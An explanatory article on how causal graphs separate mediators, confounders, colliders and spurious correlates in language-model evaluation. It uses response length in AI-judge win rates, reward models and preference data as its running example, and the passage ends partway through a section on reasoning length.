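# Causal graphs in model evaluation: telling mediators, confounders and spurious correlates apart

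## What are mediators, confounders and spurious correlates?

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows between variables stand for direct effects. Epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists use these graphs to decide which comparisons in a dataset reveal the effect of a treatment. A language model's score varies with the length of its answers, their formatting and the difficulty of the questions, and whether an evaluator should correct for such a feature depends on its position in the graph. A confounder causes both the supposed cause and the outcome. A mediator is a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. A spurious correlate predicts the outcome in the data at hand but does not cause it.

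Response length is the standard example. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran several models under three different instructions on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each prompt, an AI judge (a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two) compares the model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models tested, so with its ordinary instructions it won 50% of the time by construction. It won 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible. The win rate of Claude 2.1, a weaker model, rose from 15.7% to 24.4% with the same request for detail.

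Nobody had retrained any model between these runs. The judge may favor long answers regardless of quality, or the extra detail may have made the answers better, in which case a careful human reader would have preferred them too. The percentages are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

### How models get their scores

Where a question has a known answer, as in a multiple-choice test, evaluators count correct replies and report accuracy. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so someone has to give a verdict: a score for one answer, or a choice between two. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the response they prefer. AlpacaEval replaces the users with an AI judge, which is far cheaper. The share of comparisons that a model wins against a baseline is its win rate. (AlpacaEval averages the judge's stated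 probability of preferring the model, which comes to nearly the same thing.)

Verdicts also feed back into training. Developers collect preference data, records of which of two answers to a prompt someone preferred, and fit a reward model to them, which gives any single answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores r₁ and r₂ and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

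Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula assumes that a single score per answer can account for all the choices. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that this assumption fails when preferences are circular, as when answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are also over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and reward model scores have correlated with length independently of content since developers first applied reward models to language models. A mistake about length in the verdicts can therefore carry over into the next model's behavior.

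### Three patterns

Most reasoning in causal graphs relies on three ways of connecting three variables. The important feature of each is what happens when we adjust for the middle variable, meaning that we compare cases that share its value and then average over its values. The medical examples here come from the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020).

People who carry a lighter get lung cancer more often than people who do not. Smoking is a common cause of both: it leads people to carry lighters and also gives them cancer (lighter ← smoking → cancer). The association disappears among non-smokers, or among people who smoke equally heavily. Smoking is therefore a confounder, and adjusting for it correctly shows that carrying a lighter does not cause cancer.

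In a **chain**, a cause affects an outcome through a mediator. For example, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making blood platelets clump less (aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease), so clumping is a mediator. If aspirin works in no other way, and a researcher looks only at people whose platelets clump little, those who take aspirin and those who don't will have the same risk. Adjusting for clumping has removed the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar chain in systems that look up documents before answering, where the retrieval method determines the documents and the documents shape the answer. Comparing two retrieval methods only where they return the same documents would miss most of the effect of choosing one over the other.

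**Common effect.** A gene variant and smoking both raise the risk of heart disease, and neither affects the other (variant → heart disease ← smoking). The two are unrelated in the whole population, but they are related among heart patients, because a patient without the variant probably fell ill for another reason, such as smoking. Heart disease is a collider, and selecting on it or adjusting for it creates an association between its causes. Pearl (2009) gives a simpler example in *Causal inference in statistics*, with two fair coins and a witness who reports that at least one came up tails. Given that report, the second coin must be tails if the first shows heads, but is tails only half the time if the first shows tails, even though neither coin influenced the other. Similarly, a catalogue that lists only models that are either accurate or cheap will tend to show a negative correlation between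 accuracy and cheapness, even if the two are unrelated across all models.

A common cause and a mediator can look identical in the data. Smoking is associated with both carrying a lighter and cancer, and platelet clumping is associated with both aspirin and heart disease. Holding smoking fixed removes the association between lighters and cancer, and holding platelet clumping fixed removes the one between aspirin and heart disease. Pearl uses this to argue against an old definition of a confounder as anything associated with both the treatment and the outcome, because a mediator meets that definition without confounding anything. Telling the two apart requires knowledge from outside the data, for example that people take the aspirin before their platelets change.

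Leaving an arrow out of a graph is therefore a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for an effect, possibly a tiny one, while leaving it out means assuming there is none.

### Seeing and doing

Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x from outside and leaves every other process unchanged. In the graph, this means deleting all the arrows that point into X. P(cancer | lighter) is the cancer rate among people who carry a lighter. P(cancer | do(lighter)) is the rate there would be if someone made everybody carry one. The two rates differ because giving people lighters does not make them smokers.

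The AlpacaEval experiment was an intervention in this sense. Dubois and colleagues chose the instruction themselves and applied it to all 805 prompts, so no feature of the prompts could have determined which answers got the request for detail. The rise from 50% to 64.3% is therefore an effect of the instruction on the judge's verdicts. But they intervened on the instruction rather than on length, and a request for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

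Evaluators usually have only records of what happened. One source of such records is a router, a program that sends each incoming prompt to one of several models to balance quality against cost. Frauen and colleagues note that a router may send harder prompts to the larger model, which makes that model look worse in the records than it is. In an invented example, a router sends model A 20 easy prompts and 80 hard ones, and model B 80 easy and 20 hard.

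| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 18 of 20 correct (90%) | 68 of 80 correct (85%) |
| Hard prompts | 48 of 80 correct (60%) | 10 of 20 correct (50%) |
| All prompts received | 66 of 100 (66%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Even mix of easy and hard | 75% | 67.5% |

Model B's raw accuracy is 12 points higher than model A's, but A is more accurate on both easy and hard prompts. B leads overall mostly because the router tended to send it easier prompts. Prompt difficulty is a confounder here because it influenced both which model received a prompt and whether the reply was correct.

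To adjust for difficulty, take each model's accuracy within each class of prompt and weight both models by the same mix. The router handled 100 easy and 100 hard prompts in all, so each class gets a weight of one half. A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%, and B scores 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5%. In general notation, with S for the variables that need adjusting, this is

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

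The left side describes an intervention, sending every prompt to model x, and every term on the right comes from the router's logs. A's lead is 6 points if 80% of prompts are easy and 9 points if 20% are, so an adjusted score is always specific to a population of prompts.

A reversal like this one is called Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a treatment that seems to help patients overall but harms them within each age group, and adds the condition that the variable dividing the groups must be a confounder. The numbers in the table above can't show whether this condition holds, because the same numbers could come from a test in which it doesn't. In that test, both models receive randomly chosen prompts, and the rows separate the runs in which a software tool worked from the runs in which the model itself broke the tool.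 A breaks it in 80 runs out of 100 and B in 20. A still does better in each row, but its failures with the tool now result from choosing A. The tool's state is therefore a mediator, so a buyer needs the overall figures rather than the adjusted ones, and B is the better purchase at 78% to 66%.

Pearl's back-door criterion turns this into a rule. S can't include anything that X affects, which rules out the broken tool. The variables in S must also block every path between X and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into X, which is why S includes difficulty.

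### What the data can settle

A causal quantity is identified when the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Under Pearl's definition, this means that any two models of the world that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data also give the same value for the quantity. Frauen and colleagues give an example of a quantity that is not identified. Suppose that an AI judge is biased toward long answers and that nobody has collected unbiased human verdicts. A developer changes the system and the judge's scores go up. The change may have helped users, or it may only have made the answers longer. The scores would be the same either way, so the developer cannot determine the effect on users from them. Collecting more verdicts from that judge would only give a more precise estimate of the biased score.

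The 75% figure in the router example is right only if, within both the easy and the hard prompts, the choice of model was unrelated to anything else that affects correctness. If the router also sent A the hardest of the hard prompts, A's true accuracy is higher than 75%. Hernán and Robins stress that no analysis of the logs can confirm such an assumption, because nobody observes how B would have answered the prompts that went to A. A developer who can assign prompts to models at random doesn't need the assumption.

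Identification by adjustment also requires overlap, which Hernán and Robins call positivity. Each option must have some chance of occurring within every group that the comparison covers. If the router had sent all the hard prompts to A, there would be no record of B on hard prompts. Given B's 85% accuracy on easy prompts, its accuracy on an even mix could then be anywhere from 42.5% to 92.5%, a range that includes A's 75%. An evaluator can often check overlap by counting, unlike the assumption about what the router bases its choices on.

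Length raises the same difficulty. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) applies the condition to AlpacaEval's later, length-controlled win rate, where it requires each model to have produced at least some long and some short answers, which the benchmark does not check. One model in the paper wrote answers averaging 1,883 characters longer than its starting model's, so the paper treats its length-controlled score with suspicion.

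### Why "spurious" is the loosest of the terms

Confounder, mediator and collider each name a position in a causal graph, but a spurious correlate is any feature that predicts the outcome without causing it. The association can come from a common cause, from selection on a common effect, or from chance in a small sample. Adjustment helps with a common cause and makes things worse with a common effect. It doesn't help with chance, which calls for more data instead. Hernán and Robins dislike the word "spurious". They argue that an association from a common cause is real, and that the mistake is to read it as the effect of a treatment.

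Machine-learning researchers use the term "spurious" even more broadly. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts close to the statistical meaning, defining a spurious correlation as a relationship that is coincidental or due to an outside variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded an initial 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers tended to call a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not carry over to new data, because a person would not use it, or because relying on it could do harm.

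These tests can give different results for the same correlation, and their results don't always match whether it is causal. Bell and Wang give the example of night-time brightness and tide height, which are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both. Brightening the sky would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could use it to forecast tides reasonably well.

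In a common example, an image classifier learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then labels a cow in the desert as a camel. Changing the background changes the classifier's label but not the animal's species. The background is therefore a spurious correlate of the species but a cause of the classifier's output, so calling it "spurious" means little without specifying the outcome.

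Researchers also use "confounder" loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that most machine-learning research uses the word in a non-causal sense. Dubois and colleagues, in the paper with the verbosity experiment, call the preference for longer outputs a known confounder, treat length as an undesirable mediator, and also list it as a spurious correlate. Length cannot be all three for the same cause and outcome, because a confounder influences the cause, the cause influences a mediator, and a spurious correlate has no effect on the outcome.

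## Which of these is response length?

The position of response length in a causal graph depends on which cause and which outcome an evaluator asks about, and people who evaluate language models ask about several. Dubois and colleagues could have correctly called length a mediator, a confounder and a spurious correlate, provided that they used each term for a different question.

### One graph for each question

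A developer who has to choose between two models wants to know how the choice affects verdicts. The chosen model writes the answer, so it determines both the length and the content:

model → length → verdict

model → content → verdict

Response length is a mediator here. It can't be a confounder, because the developer picks the model before any answer exists. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a parallel from university admissions at Berkeley. In one plausible graph, an applicant's gender influences their choice of department, which influences their chance of admission. An investigator who suspects admissions officers of bias would exclude the path through department, while one who wants to know why fewer women get in would include it.

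A leaderboard involves the same choice. The plain win rate includes whatever a model gains through length. The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues is meant to exclude that gain, using a regression that predicts the verdicts for answers of equal length. The two rates measure different things, but researchers still describe the correction as if it only removed error from the plain rate. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) says that length "can confound" preference-based evaluation, and reports that a model trained with its method scored 20.40 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, and 17.30 after length control. Both scores can be right if length is a mediator.

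Asking whether the judge responds to length makes length the cause. A thorough answer needs more words, and it would also tend to win on its merits:

length → verdict

length ← content → verdict

Content is now the confounder. The prompt is another, since it affects both how long a suitable answer is and how hard it is to answer well (length ← prompt → verdict). For example, a proof requires a long answer that may well be wrong, while naming the capital of Peru takes one word that almost any model gets right. The prompt does not confound comparisons between models on AlpacaEval, because every model answers the same prompts. Dubois and colleagues still include each prompt's difficulty in their regression, but only to make the estimates more precise.

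Evaluators can remove the prompt's influence by comparing answers to the same question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, did this and also controlled for which model wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. Doubling an answer's length was still associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and with a rank 3 places better in six-turn conversations from a second dataset. This is good evidence that differences between questions don't explain the whole association, but much weaker evidence that judges reward length itself, because two answers to the same medical question can differ in how much useful advice they contain.

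*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) addresses the content problem by treating a preference for informative answers and a preference for long ones as separate biases, while noting that informative answers are usually longer. It measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. Using pairs with a known winner helps, but the gap could also arise if a better answer is easier to recognize when it is long, for example because it spells out its reasons.

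The last question is what a reward model has learned from its preference data. Imagine labelers who read carefully and pay no attention to length, and suppose that most of their pairs set a strong, wordy model against a weak, terse one:

length ← source model → content → label

Length predicts the labels without influencing anyone who assigns them, so it is a spurious correlate. A reward model could still match many of the labels by counting words. If training produces such a model, length causes its scores but is still a spurious correlate of the labels. If the labelers do like long answers, however, length causes the labels, and a reward model that favors length has learned the labelers' habits accurately, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

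### The graphs that researchers have drawn

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted the scores a reward model gave to 4,000 answers and found that they rose strongly with length. In their causal graph, reward is influenced by the features of the prompt and response that matter to people, and by length, a nuisance feature they call a confounding factor. They suggest that length may be correlated with the other features because of a common cause, or because annotators lean toward longer texts. These explanations imply different graphs, because length is a spurious correlate of the labels if there is only a common cause, but helps cause them if annotators lean toward longer texts.

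*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the human label and the true reward separate nodes. An arrow from length directly to the label represents labelers' bias, while the true reward represents what the labels ought to track. A footnote defines "true" causality as what the user believes to be true. This is a frank definition, since the preference data could not have shown that length affects the label but not the true reward.

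In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into causal factors, which are sufficient for predicting reward, and non-causal factors, which have no influence on the true reward. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model against a reward model.) They put length among the non-causal factors, giving the example that padding the solution to a mathematics problem leaves its quality unchanged but may raise its score. The assumption is reasonable for such problems but harder to accept for open-ended dialogue, which they also test, because a user who asks for a thorough explanation may be better served by a longer one.

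*Reward Bias Substitution*, by contrast, treats length as partly informative. It defines a feature as causally spurious if no arrow runs directly from the feature to the true reward, so any influence it has must pass through other features on the researcher's list. According to the paper, length does not meet this definition because a longer answer can be more comprehensive, which contributes directly to reward. Length also affects reward indirectly, for instance through hedging and flattery.

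This definition depends on what else is on the list. If a researcher added comprehensiveness as a scored feature, the direct arrow from length could become indirect, which would make length a spurious feature even though the answers and readers were the same. "Spurious" in this sense means only that length adds nothing beyond the other listed features, and shortening an answer could still do harm.

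*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a graph in which content and length are both parents of the response, and the response determines the reward. Kim and colleagues add that content and length may affect each other. This is realistic, but a causal graph can't contain a loop, and content's role depends on the direction of the effect. If content determines length, content is a confounder of length's effect on the reward. If a developer caps answers at 100 words and the model drops its caveats to fit, content is a mediator, and holding it fixed would hide part of the cap's effect.

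Kim and colleagues avoid having to choose by rewriting answers to change only their content or only their length. Their method assumes that a response divides approximately into content and length, that an editor can change one without changing the other, and that any preference between two equally long answers reflects the quality of their content. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because equally long answers can also differ in tone or layout.

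*CARE* (2026) starts from the scores instead of a graph. It infers hidden factors other than quality that influence several AI judges, then checks which visible features correlate with them. In a task on peer reviews, one inferred confounder had a correlation of about 0.49 with length and about −0.39 with average sentence length. The paper does not claim that such correlations give a unique causal explanation. The factor could be a preference for long texts or for something that long reviews tend to contain.

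Much of this disagreement is about terminology and disappears once each graph's outcome is specified. The remaining disagreement is about what readers want. Yang and colleagues assume that length has no influence on true reward, while *Reward Bias Substitution* assumes that it has some.

### An earlier dispute about spurious features

Researchers in language processing had already argued over which features a model may use. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position, that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the correct label. With two labels, this means that each label should have a probability of 0.5 given any one feature. The word "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but they count this correlation as spurious because a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in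 a sarcastic review.

Applied to length, the test requires the longer of two answers to win exactly half the time. Gardner and colleagues measure departures from this with

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of cases. If the longer answer wins 55% of 100 comparisons, z is 1, which is easily chance. If it wins 55% of 10,000, z is 10, which is not. They model the bias as a collector who throws away some of the cases that go against a pattern. A collector who discarded about 18% of the pairs in which the longer answer lost would turn an even split into 55%, and gathering more pairs in the same way would never correct it.

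Length would fail this test in almost any large preference dataset, but the failure would reveal little about why length correlates with preference. Gardner and colleagues concede that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for someone who only wants to classify real reviews accurately. On the same grounds, a developer can use length to predict users' choices, but not to find out whether a reward model understands an answer.

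Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replied that this treats two kinds of feature as one. The name "Titanic" may be correlated with positive reviews because people review famous films favorably, but replacing the name would leave the sentiment as it was. Removing the word "not" often reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a good model has to depend on it, though never on it alone. They express the difference with two probabilities:

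- The probability of necessity applies to cases that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would have been different without the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to cases that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would have produced the label.

"Titanic" is low on both necessity and sufficiency, while "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. By that definition "not" is also spurious, but they object to training a model to ignore it. In their experiments, removing necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

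The analysis also covers text length. Sufficiency is easier to judge than necessity, because we can lengthen a short answer that lost and see whether it wins. Repeating its sentences shouldn't persuade a careful reader, so length should have low sufficiency, and a judge who can be persuaded this way is biased. Necessity varies with the prompt. A full proof or a week of recipes can't fit in 20 words, so a winning answer to such a request would lose if it were cut to that length. If the prompt asks for the capital of Peru, one word works as well as a paragraph. Length therefore resembles "not" for some prompts and "Titanic" for others, so a single rule for a whole dataset will be wrong about one group.

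Shortening an answer is also usually a less well-defined change than swapping one name for another. An editor could delete filler or the crucial step, and the two edits give different probabilities of necessity.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a feature of the text that a model should ignore. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if that feature had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the feature if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. A reward model is therefore counterfactually invariant to length if each answer gets the same score that it would have had at any other length.

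Whether response length should affect a label depends on what else changes with length. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts: one that the feature does not influence, one that the feature influences but that does not affect the label, and one through which the feature affects the label. Filler belongs to the second part, and a worked example that the reader needed belongs to the third. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic customer writes a longer, more detailed product review, which other customers then find more helpful. They say that the analyst must judge, for each use, whether such a dependence is spurious. They reserve "purely spurious" for cases where the part that the feature does not influence would be enough to predict the label once the non-causal association had been removed.

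Nobody can observe one answer at every possible length, so Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, which differ depending on the causal graph. Predictions should be independent of the feature if a common cause links it to the label, but if selection of the data produces a purely spurious link, predictions should be independent of the feature among cases with the same label. These two requirements generally conflict.

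Wang and colleagues apply the idea to length. They sort answers into groups by length and penalize a reward model during training if its scores are distributed differently from one group to the next. They acknowledge that passing this check does not guarantee invariance. The penalty can also do harm if content influences length. A reward model that scored only content would then be perfectly invariant, but its scores would still be higher on average for longer answers, because fuller answers are longer, and the penalty would push it away from scoring content correctly.

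Gardner's and Veitch's tests can also contradict each other, as Eisenstein (2022) showed in *Informativeness and Invariance* with invented restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although changing the dish in a sentence would not change its sentiment. Negation predicts nothing by itself if positive and negative reviews use it equally often, although adding "not" to a sentence reverses its sentiment. The same can happen with length if extra detail makes longer answers win as often as padding makes them lose. The longer answer then wins half the time, so length passes Gardner's test even though it affects many of the verdicts. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of "spurious" is useful without knowledge of the task.

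### What the data cannot decide

That knowledge has to come from outside the data because different graphs can produce identical data. In the following invented example, length, content quality and a judge's score each have a standard deviation of 1, and the effects are linear.

| Assumed graph | Source of the length–score correlation | Correlation | Effect on the score of raising length by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
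| Content influences length, and both influence the score | 0.2 directly, plus 0.6 × 0.5 through their common cause, content | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Length influences content, and both influence the score | 0.2 directly, plus 0.6 × 0.5 by way of content | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Content influences length and the score, and length does not influence the score | 0.8 × 0.625 through content | 0.5 | 0 |

An evaluator who records only lengths and scores sees a correlation of 0.5 under all three graphs, but making answers longer would raise scores by 0.5 in one graph, by 0.2 in another and not at all in the third. Measuring content would identify the graph in which length has no effect, because in that graph length and score are unrelated among answers of equal content. It would not distinguish the other two, because content has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.62 with the score in both, and if the variables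 are normally distributed, both graphs generate data with the same distribution.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out when this happens. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states in modern terms their result that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows pointing into one variable from two others that are not connected to each other. When every pair of variables is connected, as in the first two rows of the table, there can be no v-structures, so reversing the arrow between content and length makes no difference to the data. The result assumes that the graph includes every common cause. Evaluators can usually infer even less than this result allows, because they don't measure content directly.

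D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built datasets to teach the same lesson. In each one, the outcome rises by 1 when the supposed cause rises by 1, and the cause has a correlation of 0.7 with a third variable. If the third variable is a confounder, adjusting for it gives the correct effect, 0.5. If it is a mediator, the total effect is 1, and adjusting for it gives only the direct effect, 0. If it is a collider, the correct effect is again 1, and adjusting for it wrongly gives 0.55. The summary statistics and plots don't show which answer is correct.

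When expert knowledge isn't enough to decide which way an arrow points, they suggest using the order of events. For example, people take aspirin before their platelets change. But the order of events doesn't tell us the direction of the arrow between content and length, because a model produces both with the same words.

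## How do users, prompts and question difficulty confound the data?

The order of events helps place some variables in the causal graph, though it can't separate an answer's content from its length. A user's goals and a question's difficulty are set before the model answers. The answer can't change them, so they can't mediate its effect on a verdict or score. They can be confounders if they influence both the answer's characteristics and its verdict or score.

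### People who write their own prompts

On Chatbot Arena, the person who judges two answers also wrote the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that collecting preferences this way confounds the data, because people's goals shape both what they ask and which answers they prefer.

They treat a prompt x and two answers y and y′ as a treatment, and the label as its outcome. L(x; y, y′) is the label that a person would give on seeing those texts: 1 for preferring y, and 0 for preferring y′. Each person has such a label for every possible combination of texts, but a dataset contains only the labels for texts that people actually saw. Three assumptions are enough to get from these labels to the average over everyone:

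- Consistency: a person's recorded label is the one that L assigns to the texts they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: which texts people see is unrelated to how they would judge any given texts.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

It then follows that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of all people who would prefer y, and the right side is the share among those who saw the texts. Even then, the labels determine only the difference between two answers' reward scores, because adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the result of any comparison.

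The unconfoundedness assumption fails when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population of medical experts and laypeople. The experts ask more about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon, and their profession also makes them more likely to prefer such answers. Expertise therefore affects both which answers a person sees and which one they prefer.

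Suppose, for example, that experts prefer the longer of two answers 80% of the time and laypeople 40% of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the specialist questions and 10% of the everyday ones. In the logs, the longer answer then wins 76% of comparisons on specialist questions and 44% on everyday ones. Specialist questions seem to call for longer answers, although the type of question has no effect on anyone's verdict. A developer who acted on the logs would give long answers to laypeople who ask specialist questions, even though laypeople prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time.

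Assigning prompts at random fixes this. If equal numbers of experts and laypeople judged randomly chosen questions, the longer answer would win 60% of the time on both types of question, and the false pattern would disappear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomized experiments with a representative population of labelers the gold standard.

Random assignment doesn't remove disagreement between experts and laypeople. The 60% figure describes neither group, so a model trained on the average could serve both badly. Random assignment also makes people judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and a layperson may have little idea what a good answer to a specialist question looks like. Developers don't need random assignment if they only want to predict how current users will react to answers to their own questions, because the ordinary logs already pair those users with those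 questions.

If the data record each person's goal, the developer can adjust for it instead by estimating preferences separately for each group of people with the same goal. Frauen and colleagues describe preference data differently, with the prompt as the confounder and the pair of answers as the treatment. The difference matters in practice because every dataset records the prompt, but few record the user's goal.

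### Features that rarely come apart

Positivity can't strictly hold for text, since hardly any combination of prompt and answers occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of features, including length, determine how people judge a text, and require only that every combination of those features can occur. In one of their examples, complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, and a reward model has little data for learning the value of each quality.

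They tested the effect of such correlations with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. To know the right verdict in every case, they computed it from a formula:

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

The reward models' training data included the texts and the winner of each pair, but not the two scores. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the sets differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, and the other used only pairs in which the more truthful answer followed instructions less well.

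| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by almost seven points on conflicting pairs but by less than two on similar pairs, so testing only on similar pairs would hardly have revealed the problem. Conflicting pairs seem to be harder anyway, since accuracy on them was 4.8 points lower than on similar pairs even without any correlation, but the gap grew to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9.

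The explanation is that only conflicting pairs show how much each quality counts. When one answer is better on both, it wins under any positive weights. If the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 50% at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and about 14% at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row of the table is close to what a developer would get from the unaltered dataset.

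Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as limited overlap rather than confounding. The formula determined every label, so no hidden goal affected the labels, and with unlimited data the reward model could still learn the correct weights. Collecting more pairs therefore helps, especially pairs in which the features conflict. For example, to learn whether people want completeness or length, a developer would need comparisons between short complete answers and long incomplete ones.

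### When the goal determines the prompt

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment does involve confounding. It uses an expanded version of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset in two parts. In one part, people asked for assistance, and the more helpful answer counts as preferred. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior, and the less harmful answer counts as preferred. The expanded version adds synthetic labels so that every pair of answers has one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This let the researchers vary how often the labeler's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

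All three reward models take the labeler's goal as an input. The base model appends the goal to its numerical representation of the text. The multihead model first computes a representation that doesn't depend on the goal, then passes it to one of two scoring functions, depending on the goal.

The adversarial model adds a second network to the multihead design, which tries to guess the labeler's goal from the representation. Training adjusts the representation to minimize

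(error in predicting verdicts) − λ × (error in guessing the goal)

while the second network tries to guess as well as it can. The constant λ, which they set to 1, determines how much the second term counts. The goal stands in for the type of prompt, which the training data do not record. If the representation carries no trace of the prompt type, the scoring functions can't mistake it for a reason to prefer an answer.

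| Training cases where goal and prompt type match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as when a person who wants helpfulness judges answers to a harmful request. The adversarial model did best when the training data contained some mismatched cases, and its lead over the multihead model was largest when those cases were fairly rare. When there were none, all three models scored below 55%, and the adversarial model did slightly worse than the other two.

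No architecture could have reliably solved this last case. If nobody who wanted helpfulness ever judged a harmful request, the data don't show what such a person would prefer, so the model's answer depends on its built-in assumptions. The adversarial term can reduce the model's reliance on the prompt type, but it can't add the missing judgments.

On an ordinary test set of matched cases, the adversarial model trained on fully matched data scored 68.4%, against 64.1% for the base model. A developer who tested only on matched cases would have picked the adversarial model, even though it did worst on mismatched cases.

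The experiment is also easier than real life because the models knew each labeler's goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from demographics and past interactions. A rough guess at someone's goal would usually remove only part of the confounding, but random assignment works without knowing the goals.

### Does longer reasoning cause mistakes?

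Difficulty can confound benchmark scores even when there is an answer key and no judge who might like long answers. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hard questions lead to longer working and also to more mistakes:

reasoning length ← difficulty → mistake

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured the first of these arrows in four openly available models. They divided competition mathematics problems into three equal groups by how often each model solved them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 used an average of 5,300 tokens for the easiest group and 15,700 for the hardest. Longer reasoning would therefore correlate with wrong answers across all the questions,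 even if every extra token had helped.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same question removes this problem. Hassid and colleagues had each of four models try every question 20 times, then compared the accuracy of the shortest attempt, the longest and a random one. On the mathematics problems, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model was right 63.4% of the time on its shortest attempts, 47.7% on random ones and 28.9% on its longest. For R1, the largest model, the figures were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, R1's shortest attempts were no better than random ones (75.8% against 76.2%), but its longest were again much worse, at 63.1%.

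These comparisons hold the question fixed, but not what happens during an attempt. A model that takes a wrong turn early may write a lot while trying to recover, and may still get the answer wrong:

reasoning length ← wrong turn → mistake

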